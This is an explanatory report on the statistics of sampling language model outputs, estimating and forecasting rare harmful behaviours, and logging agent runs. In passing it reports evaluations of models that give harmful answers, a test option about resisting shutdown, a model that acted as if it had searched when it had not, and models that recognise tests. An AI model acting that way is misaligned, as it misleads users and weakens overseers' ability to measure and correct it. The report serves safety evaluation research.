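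Many participants did not know why the passages disagreed. Some thought the assistant had looked up wrong information or become confused by conflicting material, but a model can produce different answers just because it samples each token. A developer who similarly blames a wrong answer on a faulty document will look for that document, and may never think to run the same input again.

*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) reports a smaller experiment in which 19 people at a university, nearly all graduate students, read answers that GPT-4 had given at temperature 1. Each participant worked on one of four questions and saw the answers in three ways: a single reply, ten replies as plain text, and ten replies with similar passages highlighted in the same colour. After each, they filled in questionnaires about their workload,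 trust in the system and how humanlike it seemed.

The main statistical test found no significant effect of the display on any questionnaire. Some follow-up comparisons gave p-values of 0.02 to 0.04, but these mostly compared people who had worked on different questions, and the researchers warned that they were "possibly faulty". With so many comparisons and so few people, a few low p-values would be likely even if there were no real differences.

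The experiment by Swoopes and colleagues neither confirmed nor refuted its hypothesis that a single response fosters undue trust and makes people see the model as more human. Nineteen participants were too few to rule out a moderate effect, and most were computer scientists who began with little tendency to see machines as human. Reif and colleagues nonetheless write in the introduction to a later paper that the study showed both effects.

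The follow-up interviews give the idea some support, but participants interpreted variation in different ways. One said they would be more inclined to trust a single answer, and that several different ones showed the model had "no idea what it's talking about". Another took differing answers as a sign of how much the model knew. A third thought variation made the model seem more human, because a person asked the same thing ten times would also vary. So an interface that shows ten replies may reveal the variation without leading everyone to the same conclusion.

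Agreement between replies also made people more confident, sometimes too confident. One participant said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". A logic puzzle from the experiment shows why that is risky. Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, Olive has a sister, Keira is the oldest child in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The answer is Clarissa, the only one who can have an elder brother. Yet of the ten GPT-4 replies that Swoopes and colleagues print, eight open by naming Keira. In two of those eight, the reasoning that follows leads to Clarissa, but the first sentence is never corrected. A reader who counted opening sentences would pick the wrong girl with some confidence, and the single reply that the paper shows also names Keira. Agreement is useful to a developer who wants to know what the model tends to answer, but it does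 not show that the answer is right.

The two experiments suggest that disagreement between answers affects people more than the number of answers. Lee and colleagues made the disagreement obvious by putting two countries' names at the top of competing passages. In the experiment by Swoopes and colleagues, replies differed more for some questions than for others, and people who asked which planet is denser saw ten replies with the same main answer. A developer who samples a model ten times may likewise become more careful if the answers conflict, or surer than she should be if they are similar.

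### Vivid failures and rare ones

Three lines of psychological research on how people judge frequencies are relevant to selective display, and they do not all predict the same mistake.

Tversky and Kahneman's *Availability* (1973) described the availability heuristic, in which people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, participants listened to lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had famous men and less famous women. Of the 99 participants who judged whether a list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Another group recalled more of the famous names than the less famous ones, which may explain the error. Similarly, a developer can easily recall a rude reply that a colleague posted last week, while the hundreds of dull, acceptable replies around it are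 hard to recall even if she read them all, so she may overestimate how often the model is rude.

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports experiments on how people make estimates when they never see part of the evidence, whereas availability concerns what they remember. Participants earned money for accurately estimating the average of a set of numbers, but they saw only part of the set, selected to favour numbers that agreed with their first impression. To estimate well, they had to correct for the missing numbers. Suppose a computer draws six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, each equally likely, and shows only those above 100. A participant sees 110, 130, 130 and 150, which average 130, and knows that two numbers are missing. Those two must each be 50, 70 or 90, so she should expect them to average 70, and her best estimate for all six is 110.

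A substantial fraction of Enke's participants averaged only the numbers they could see. Further experiments suggested that many of them did not think of the missing numbers, and that the error was more common when the calculation was more complex. This error, called selection neglect, can occur even when people have the information they need to correct for it. Many developers lack that information because nobody has told them what the filter removes or how outputs are selected for an alert.

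Selection neglect can make an estimate too high or too low. Someone who assumes the outputs they see are representative will overestimate how often a behaviour occurs if an alert singles it out, and underestimate it if a filter removes most instances.

The third line of work deals with rare events. For *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half read a description of the odds. The others learned about the options by pressing two buttons as often as they liked and seeing the outcomes, then made a single choice that counted. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 or a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 and a 90% chance of losing nothing. The gamble loses slightly more on average, but 72% of the students who had learned by pressing buttons chose it, compared with 36% of those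 who had read the odds.

The students who pressed buttons typically stopped after about 15 presses across both options. Someone who tries the gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss. In a 2006 reply, Fox and Hadar argued that such small samples accounted for most of the difference, since students who had never seen the loss had little reason to fear it. Later researchers found some difference even when the samples people saw matched the true odds, so small samples may not explain all of it. Small samples are still the cause a developer can do most about, because she can draw more outputs.

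People in the same office can underestimate or overestimate how often a rare model behaviour occurs. Suppose a hundred engineers each send the same message to a support agent ten times, and the agent gives a harmful reply 2% of the time. About 82 of them will see no harmful reply, and most of those will probably conclude that the agent is safe on this message. The other 18 will each see at least one harmful reply in ten, which suggests at least five times the true rate. If the hundred pooled their counts, they would get the rate right, with about 20 harmful replies in 1,000. But only the 18 have harmful replies to post, so a newcomer who reads the team's chat channel sees a string of them, even though she would most likely see none if she tried the agent herself.

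How people respond to a warning also depends on whether they learn the odds from a description or from experience. In Hertwig and colleagues' experiment, people who read about the rare loss avoided it more than people who had sampled the outcomes themselves. An engineer who reads "this agent sometimes deletes customer records" may therefore give the risk much more weight than a colleague who has used the agent for a week without trouble, who may give it almost none, though neither has learned how often the deletions happen.

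These experiments used names, numbers and gambles, so applying them to language models is an inference. It is a reasonable one because in both cases somebody sees part of a distribution and has to judge the whole. None of the language model studies described above tested it directly by showing people outputs chosen by a known display rule and comparing their estimates of a behaviour's frequency with its true rate. Those studies recorded how people wrote prompts, whether they expected correct answers, how well they understood a passage or how much they trusted a system.

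### Researchers and professional developers

Professional developers differ from the participants in these experiments in ways that could make their judgments of a model more or less accurate. They usually know that a model samples its answers, and they can write a script that runs an input a thousand times. But many more of the outputs they see come through alerts, dashboards and colleagues, and they may have formed firm views of a model over months of use.

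The interviews by Reif and colleagues come closest to covering this group, although only two of the 13 researchers worked in industry. The interviewees did not share the basic misunderstanding that Lee and colleagues found. One complained that when comparing prompts, "a single output from model A could have also come from model B". The interviewees thought about typical outputs, spread and outliers, and considered rare outputs especially important for reliability and safety.

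The researchers knew about the distribution of outputs but had no good way to judge it. About 61% said they often started with automatic metrics, but several found that these missed what mattered, such as whether a reply showed empathy. They also had no shared idea of when two texts are similar. One researcher had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet, and got many plots in which the boy was called Joe and the dog Fido. She wondered whether such stories should count as similar. The answer affects any estimate of variety, since the stories have different plots but repeat the same names.

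The developers habitually sampled five to ten outputs, which is usually enough to show that a prompt that worked once does not work reliably, but far too few to catch the rare outputs they worried about. People who know that one output can mislead may still place too much trust in a sample of ten.

The interview findings call for caution because they rely on people's own accounts of what they do, and because one author did the initial sorting of the remarks into themes. The interviewers also said at the start that they were looking for uses for a new graph-based display of outputs, which became GROVE, and this may have encouraged complaints about long lists of text. The interviews show that experienced people have trouble judging distributions of text, but not how wrong their judgements are.

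Working with a model for longer may not correct mistaken impressions of it. Reif and colleagues cite He, Naphade and Huang's *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), a study of people who prompted a model to label data but had no correct labels to check against. Over several rounds of revision, they often failed to improve the model's performance. They could form an impression from each new set of outputs, but without a reliable count of successes and failures, they couldn't check whether it was right.

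The findings are harder to apply to newer models, though not necessarily less serious. The experiments used systems such as GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2, which made mistakes often enough for people to see them in a short session. A newer model that fails once in a thousand runs deserves more trust than an older one that failed once in ten. But a developer who reads ten of the newer model's outputs will almost certainly miss the failure, and screenshots from the few people who do see it will be more surprising.

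## How many outputs are needed to estimate a behaviour

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of a model's outputs, and a developer draws n of them independently, her chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

This is the pass@k formula, applied to the behaviour instead of success. If each output has a 1% chance of showing the behaviour, a sample of twenty will contain no instance 82% of the time, and a developer needs 299 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

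| True share p | Outputs for a 50% chance | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If a behaviour appears in a small fraction p of outputs, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3/p outputs, so a behaviour ten times rarer takes ten times as many. At a minute each, the 299 outputs needed for a rate of 1% take about five hours to read, and the 29,956 needed for a rate of 0.01% take about 500 hours.

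The formula applies only to fair, independent draws, so it does not apply to repeated runs at temperature zero or to outputs selected by an alert. Logs in which some runs are more likely to be kept than others can be used only if the estimate is corrected for each run's inclusion probability.

### Zero and small counts

A developer who has looked for a behaviour without finding it can use the same formula to put an upper bound on its rate. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which the chance of seeing no instances in n outputs is 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is about 3/n for large n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 outputs without an instance, the upper bound is about 1%.

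The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than one test in twenty would find no instances of the behaviour. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n, since that probability also depends on what the developer knew beforehand.

The engineer tried the refund message ten times, saw no denial and reported that the agent never denies refunds, but ten outputs were very weak evidence for that claim. The true denial rate was 1.9%, while the exact upper bound after no denials in ten outputs is 26% (the rule of three gives 30%, because it is rough for small n). She could have reported that the agent probably denies this request less than about a quarter of the time.

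A count of zero also causes problems when a developer compares two rates as a ratio. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the observed share K/N with (K + ½)/(N + 1), a correction called Jeffreys smoothing. Zero instances in 300 outputs then becomes 0.17%. This keeps the ratio finite, but the nonzero estimate is not evidence that the behaviour occurs.

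When the behaviour does appear, the usual 95% interval is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error measures how much the share would typically vary from one sample to another. For a share s of n independent outputs, it is the square root of s(1 − s)/n. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends intervals of this kind for benchmarks with many questions, but they fail for small counts. For one denial in fifty runs, the interval goes from −1.9% to 5.9%, which includes impossible negative rates.

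The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this. Its lower end is the rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the rate at which a count at least as low would have a 2.5% chance. The interval tends to be slightly wider than necessary, but this matters little when a developer has only a few instances.

| Outputs with the behaviour | Observed share | 95% interval |
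|---|---|---|
| 1 of 50 | 2% | 0.05% to 10.7% |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 2.5% to 55.6% |
| 20 of 100 | 20% | 12.7% to 29.2% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 20% | 17.6% to 22.6% |

The second row roughly matches the sample size of the researchers who read five to ten outputs to form an impression of a model, and its interval covers more than half of all possible rates. Even large samples leave a lot of uncertainty about rare behaviour. Ten instances in 10,000 outputs give an interval from 0.048% to 0.18%, so the true rate could be about half the observed 0.1% or nearly double it.

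### More prompts or more repeats

So far every output has come from the same prompt. Developers more often want a rate across many prompts, such as all the messages customers might send a support agent. With a budget of 200 outputs, they could send 200 prompts once each, 10 prompts 20 times each, or something in between.

Each prompt has its own rate for the behaviour. Let B be the variance of those rates between prompts, and W the average variance within a prompt, which comes from the model's random sampling. With m prompts drawn at random and k repeats of each, the variance of the overall average is

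B/m + W/(mk)

and the standard error is its square root. More repeats shrink only the second term, but more prompts shrink both.

For example, if a behaviour has an overall rate of 10% and its rate varies widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, then B = 0.03 and W = 0.06.

| Prompts | Repeats of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 2.1 points |
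| 100 | 2 | 2.4 points |
| 50 | 4 | 3.0 points |
| 20 | 10 | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 20 | 5.7 points |

Every row uses 200 outputs. The last row has the largest error because its average depends heavily on which ten prompts the developer happened to pick, and repeating those prompts does not reduce this dependence.

A developer who treats the 200 outputs in the last row as independent will calculate a standard error of 2.1 points instead of 5.7. The simplest safeguard is to average the repeats for each prompt, then calculate the standard error from the ten averages. Similar prompts cause the same problem. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, a standard error that allowed for the grouping was three times as large as one that ignored it. Miller measured this gap on related questions, although *evalci* (2026), a paper about software for comparing evaluations,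 attributes it to repeated sampling of one item. Repeats need the same kind of adjustment, but its size may be quite different.

Repeats are still necessary when the developer cares about one particular prompt. If a bank's agent must handle a fraud report correctly, a good average over 200 other messages is weak evidence that it will. Repeats are also the only way to estimate pass^5, the chance that five attempts at the same task all succeed, and to tell whether failures are spread across prompts or confined to a few.

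Sometimes good prompts are scarce or expensive. If a new prompt costs c times as much as one more output, the best number of repeats is

k = √(cW/B)

With the values above, ten repeats per prompt is the best choice when a new prompt costs fifty times as much as an output. Agent tasks can be this expensive because a person may have to build a working environment and write a grader for each one. The developer can estimate B and W from a pilot with at least two repeats per prompt. The variance of the prompts' averages is B + W/k, so she has to subtract W/k, the part due to sampling, to estimate the real variation between prompts.

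Miller calculates how much repeated answers reduce variance when the set of questions is fixed. In his example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so the variance between questions (B) is 1/12 and the average variance within a question (W) is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the average score by a third, four cut it by half, and unlimited repeats would cut it by only two thirds. If a model answers with a single token and its provider makes token probabilities available, a developer can use the probability of the correct token directly, which removes the sampling variance without repeats.

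Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove noise. If the questions in his example are true-or-false, a model at temperature zero always gets a question right if its chance of a correct answer at temperature 1 is above 50%, and always gets it wrong otherwise. W falls to zero but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance for one answer per question stays the same and repeats can no longer reduce it. The average score can also change. If the chances run from one third to 1, the average is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature zero.

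### Telling two prompts apart

Developers often compare two versions of a prompt to see which makes the model behave better. In the earlier example, the old prompt gives good replies 60% of the time and the new one 80%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. With ten outputs from each prompt, it is 20 points, as large as the difference itself. With 100 from each, it is about 6 points, so an observed gap of 20 points would have a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 32. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference that is significant at the conventional 5% level, the developer needs about 80 outputs from each prompt.

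She should test both versions on the same set of customer messages and look at the difference for each message. Some messages are hard under either instruction, and taking the difference removes much of that shared difficulty. Miller illustrates this with invented scores for two models on a mathematics test. Each score has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the difference has a standard error of 1.0 if the two are treated as unrelated. If the models' scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, the paired calculation reduces this to 0.7.

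The size of a gap between two models' scores can be a poor guide to whether the gap is real. In the same invented data, one model leads by 2.5 points on the mathematics test, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.8, which excludes zero. The other leads by 2.7 points on a multilingual test of 2,500 questions, but the interval includes zero, running from 6.1 points in its favour to 0.7 points against. The multilingual test consists of 250 questions, each asked in ten languages, so it contains much less independent evidence than its length suggests. *evalci* also warns that two runs of the same model may differ by more than the reported difference between two models.

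Pairing also affects the choice between more messages and more repeats. It cancels variation between messages but not the random sampling of each reply, so sampling accounts for more of the remaining noise. Suppose the values of B and W above apply to both instructions, and the messages' rates under the two have a correlation of 0.9. Testing 200 messages once under each instruction then gives a standard error of 2.5 points for the difference, while testing ten messages twenty times under each gives 3.5 points. Using more messages is still better, but the advantage is smaller than when estimating a single rate.

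Choosing the best-scoring of many prompts brings back the problem of selection. If an engineer tries twenty prompts that all succeed 60% of the time and tests each on ten outputs, there is a 61% chance that at least one scores 90% or higher. She may adopt that prompt and report its score, although it is no better than the rest. Testing it again on new outputs gives an unbiased estimate of its success rate.

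### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

A model that answers a million messages a day and gives a harmful reply to one in a million will give an average of one harmful reply a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such reply in testing, a developer would need about three million outputs. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn about a behaviour before it appears, or from far fewer outputs than ordinary sampling requires.

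Many of these methods start from the elicitation probability, the probability that one fixed input produces the behaviour when the model is sampled. A single output shows only whether the behaviour occurred on that run, whereas the elicitation probability distinguishes an input that produces the behaviour once in a hundred runs from one that produces it once in a billion.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that many apparently safe inputs have a small but non-zero probability of producing a harmful output. They gave five open-weight models 313 requests that a safe model should refuse, without any wording designed to get round refusals. They generated one greedy output and 10,000 random samples for each request, and a second model judged which outputs were harmful.

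| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy output | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000, about 63% of requests would show a "harmful" output even for a model that never produced any. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make errors, so the exact percentages should be read with caution. A uniform error rate would less easily explain the large differences between models.

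### Forecasting from the ten highest scores

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses elicitation probabilities from a small test to predict how a model will behave on many more inputs. For example, a developer might have 1,000 test inputs, none of which produces the behaviour often, and want to know how likely the behaviour is on the worst of 100,000 deployment inputs. The method assumes that the test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution.

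They define two main measures of what could go wrong over n deployment inputs. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them. The aggregate risk is the chance that the behaviour appears at least once when the model answers each input once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ is the elicitation probability of the first input, and so on. The two can be very different. If 10,000 inputs each have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the worst-query risk is only 0.01%, but the aggregate risk is about 63%. A developer who looked for one especially dangerous input would find none, and the behaviour would still probably occur.

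In the first of the forecast's four steps, the researchers estimate the elicitation probability p of each test input, either by sampling many outputs or by calculating the probability of one particular output from the model's token probabilities.

They then convert each p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

using natural logarithms. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in a hundred has −1.53, and 50% has 0.37. The score increases with p and has no upper or lower limit, so a forecast made on this scale always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

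In the third step, they fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. The horizontal axis is the score, and the vertical axis is the logarithm of the share of test inputs that score at least that high. With 1,000 test inputs, the highest score is plotted at a share of one in 1,000 and the tenth highest at ten in 1,000. The reason to expect a line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is nearly straight on these axes. The researchers expect elicitation scores to behave this way by analogy with the regular improvement of language models during training, so the line is a plausible assumption that still needs testing.

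Finally, they extend the line. If its equation is log(share) = aψ + b, the score that one input in n should reach is

ψ = −(log n + b)/a

where a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. The corresponding probability is exp(−exp(−ψ)), and this is the forecast of the worst-query risk for n inputs. To forecast the aggregate risk, they draw a simulated set of n elicitation probabilities, using the test data for ordinary inputs and the extended line for the extreme ones.

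Suppose that, among 1,000 test inputs, the highest elicitation probability is one in 1,000, the tenth highest is one in 10,000, and the fitted line passes through both points.

| Share of inputs at or above this level | Score ψ | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.65 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% | Forecast |

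Each tenfold increase in the number of inputs adds about 0.29 to the score. The worst of 100,000 inputs should therefore produce the behaviour about once in 49 attempts, compared with once in 1,000 for the worst input in the test.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for hazardous information about 19 topics. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each topic, and the researchers divided them into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not been trained to act as assistants. To reduce the computation needed, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer to each request.

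The baseline, called the log-normal method, fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test inputs, so ordinary requests influence its forecasts as much as extreme ones do.

| Forecasts of worst-query risk | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The line method's average error of 1.7 powers of ten corresponds to a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the baseline. But 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of more than 3,000. A developer cannot tell from a forecast alone whether it is roughly right or very wrong.

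A forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release a model that needs more work, while one that is too high may only waste time. The line method was too low about a third of the time, less than half as often as the baseline. An unbiased method would be too low about half the time, so the line method tends to overestimate, which is the safer error.

It was also more accurate on aggregate risk. With 1,000 test inputs, its average error was 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

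These tests measure the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which is lower than the probability of getting any useful answer, because a model could give the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku to address this. They drew 100 outputs for each of 10,000 inputs, or 500 per input where the behaviour was especially rare, and checked whether each output contained a key term. The average error for the worst-query risk fell to 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5, compared with 0.47 when they assumed that the worst deployment input would match the worst test input. This is encouraging, but the behaviour had to be common enough to show up in a few hundred samples and the deployment sets had at most 10,000 inputs, so the problem was easier than forecasting something that happens once in a billion runs.

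The researchers also tested a less adversarial setting. They generated about 100,000 system prompts that set up an assistant for fields such as sales or medicine, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown. For individual questions, the line method's average error was about 0.06 powers of ten, half that of the baseline. The researchers note that a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it would do as an agent.

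Relying on ten points makes the forecast vulnerable to chance. Another random test set would have a different top ten, and a small change in the slope becomes a large change in the forecast when extrapolated over two or three powers of ten. Increasing the test from 100 inputs to 1,000 reduced the average error for worst-query risk by about 0.7 powers of ten. The researchers never checked a forecast against a deployment set more than about a thousand times larger than the test, because that would have required millions of inputs. They also didn't give uncertainty ranges, which would help a developer spot unreliable forecasts.

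### Estimating small probabilities directly

Other methods deliberately look for instances of the rare behaviour, then correct the estimate to account for this. The main technique is importance sampling. A researcher samples from an altered distribution in which the behaviour is common. They then weight each instance by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in 10,000 from the original model and one in ten from the altered version. Among 500 altered samples, about 50 will contain it, each with a weight of 0.001. The weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of about one in 10,000, which matches the original probability.

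Angell and colleagues used this to estimate elicitation probabilities. They adjusted each model's internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) to make an unsafe version, then sampled from that version. Their estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times as many outputs. The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to a closed model. It can also underestimate the probability if the altered version rarely produces the kind of harmful answer the original would give.

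The same experiments show that the elicitation probability for one input is a poor guide to the probability for similar inputs. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get round refusals. In one case, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million for the original request to 19% for the worst rewording. A developer who had sampled the original 10,000 times would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

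Estimates from 30% of the rewordings closely predicted the worst case among the other 70%. But the split was random, and with 25 rewordings of each request, almost every request had versions in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method can predict behaviour on new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting behaviour on entirely new requests.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a related problem called low-probability estimation, which is to estimate how often inputs from a specified distribution will make a model produce a particular token under greedy decoding. Angell and colleagues instead study how outputs vary for a fixed input.

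To check estimates against true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran three very small models on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions, such as strings of Python code or English words. They chose target tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Ordinary sampling would rarely produce the target in that many runs.

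They compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which does not need to find any input that produces the target. One version records the model's activations on ordinary inputs and splits the activations for each input into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and counts how many would produce the target. This works well only if the two parts are roughly independent.

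Importance sampling gave better estimates than the other approach in Wu and Hilton's tests, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the other approach because searching for an example is sometimes hopeless. A program might scramble its input so thoroughly that nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, yet spread its outputs so evenly that their probabilities would be easy to estimate. The largest model tested had only four layers, and every target was a single token, whereas the behaviours that worry developers usually involve long answers or a series of actions.

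*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with a new scoring rule for comparing estimates and a method that approaches the rare event in stages. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) also works in stages, but needs only a model's replies. To study extremely long answers, for example, a researcher could start with 100 random inputs, keep the ten that give the longest replies, and generate variations on them whose replies are at least as long. If each stage keeps a tenth of the inputs, an input that survives three stages is in roughly the most extreme thousandth.

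Eshra and colleagues applied this method to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open-weight models, using as few as 200 runs per estimate. They measured excessive length in all twelve models and repetitive text in the open-weight ones. Their inputs were strings of tokens that a mathematical procedure picked from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates changed considerably depending on which model's vocabulary they used. They warn that the results are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often users would see these behaviours.

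*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) addresses inaccurate forecasts by training the agent so that its rare failures are easier to forecast with an existing method, rather than by improving the method.

### Test inputs and deployment inputs

Every estimate depends on the inputs used to measure it, and users may send different ones. A developer can measure a rate on her test prompts to within a tenth of a percentage point and still be wrong about the rate in the product. Jones and colleagues set this problem aside by drawing test and deployment inputs from the same source, though they note that people trying to misuse a model may adapt their requests to that model.

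Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to narrow the gap by using real conversations. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of these replies with a given fault to forecast how often the fault would appear in the new model's real conversations, and later compared the forecast with those conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models, after removing identifying details.

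For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, although the forecasts included a change to the method made after the model's release. Across the releases, when the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI also tested with deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that each kind would stay as common as in the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation, because many of the rates had barely changed.

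The largest error was for a fault in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. Because the inputs then matched, any remaining error came from differences between the simulation and the product, such as tools that behaved differently. Those differences explained most of the large errors. With a perfect simulation, the change in inputs would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5.

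In this case, the shift in inputs reduced the forecasts' accuracy less than the test environment did. But the researchers compared successive versions of the same chatbot, whose users probably asked for similar things from one release to the next. Williams and colleagues caution that the result may not hold when a model gains major new abilities. Even here, older inputs gave poorer forecasts. The average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent conversations.

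Ordinary tests also differ from real use in ways that a model may notice. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts as real use or a test. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running the test more often gives a more precise estimate of how often a behaviour occurs in tests, not how often it occurs in real use.

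Large samples are needed even when the inputs are realistic. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest simulating risky conversations more often and correcting for the imbalance afterwards, much as importance sampling does. That would help only if the old conversations include the kind of situation that causes the failure. If a new model can send payments and the old one could not, a million of the old model's conversations may include none in which the new model could pay the wrong person.

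## What to log and how to sample the logs

OpenAI could replay old conversations through a new model because it had stored them. A developer can use a log to learn about an output distribution in two ways. If the log holds enough runs and she knows how the software chose which to keep, she can estimate how often a behaviour occurred. If each record holds the full input and settings, she can also resend the input and draw as many new outputs as she needs. Resending stops working when the provider retires the model, so a good log supports both uses.

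### What each record should hold

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides the record of an agent's run into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts. The execution is a loop in which the model writes text, calls tools and receives their results until something stops it. The outputs are the final submission and its grading. Which questions a reader can answer about the run depends on which of these items were logged.

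| Part | What to record | Question with no answer if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Full input, with system prompt and tool definitions | Did the agent break an instruction or follow one? |
| Inputs | Exact model version and date | Do two runs come from the same model? |
| Inputs | Sampling settings and seed | Are two outputs independent draws from the same distribution? |
| Execution | Every output, with discarded candidates and retries | How often does a single attempt succeed? |
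| Execution | Token probabilities, where available | Was a choice nearly certain or nearly a tie? |
| Execution | Reasoning, marked as raw or summarised | Did the model write down a risk before acting? |
| Execution | Tool calls and results | Did the agent do what it told the user it had done? |
| Execution | Errors and the reason the run stopped | Did the model fail, or did it run out of time? |
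| Outputs | Final submission, with the grader's input, rubric and decision | Would a corrected grader give the same score? |

The full input in an agent test can be hard to reconstruct because the benchmark supplies the task, the scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and runs the loop) may add instructions, and the model's provider may add a system prompt. If the support agent denies a refund because its system prompt forbids refunds after thirty days, the denial looks like a mistake in a log that holds only the customer's message. That log also wouldn't show whether an agent that escalates every case had a refund tool. The log should hold the final text that the model received, because a label such as "refund prompt, version 3" doesn't identify that text if somebody later edits version 3 without renaming it.

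An agent's behaviour also depends on the state of the systems it uses. An order that was "shipped" when the agent looked it up in March may be "delivered" in April, so a developer who wants to repeat the run needs to use a copy of the March database or replay the stored tool results.

A model's name may not identify which version produced an output. Michaelov and colleagues count three versions of GPT-4o and note that the default may change with each release. They also note that changes to ChatGPT do not always reach all users at once, so two people may be using different models on the same day. If half the runs in a log come from a version that denies 1% of refund requests and half from one that denies 5%, the logged denial rate will be 3%, which is wrong for both versions. A developer can keep a copy of an open-weight model and go back to it, but if a provider withdraws a closed model,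 only the stored outputs remain.

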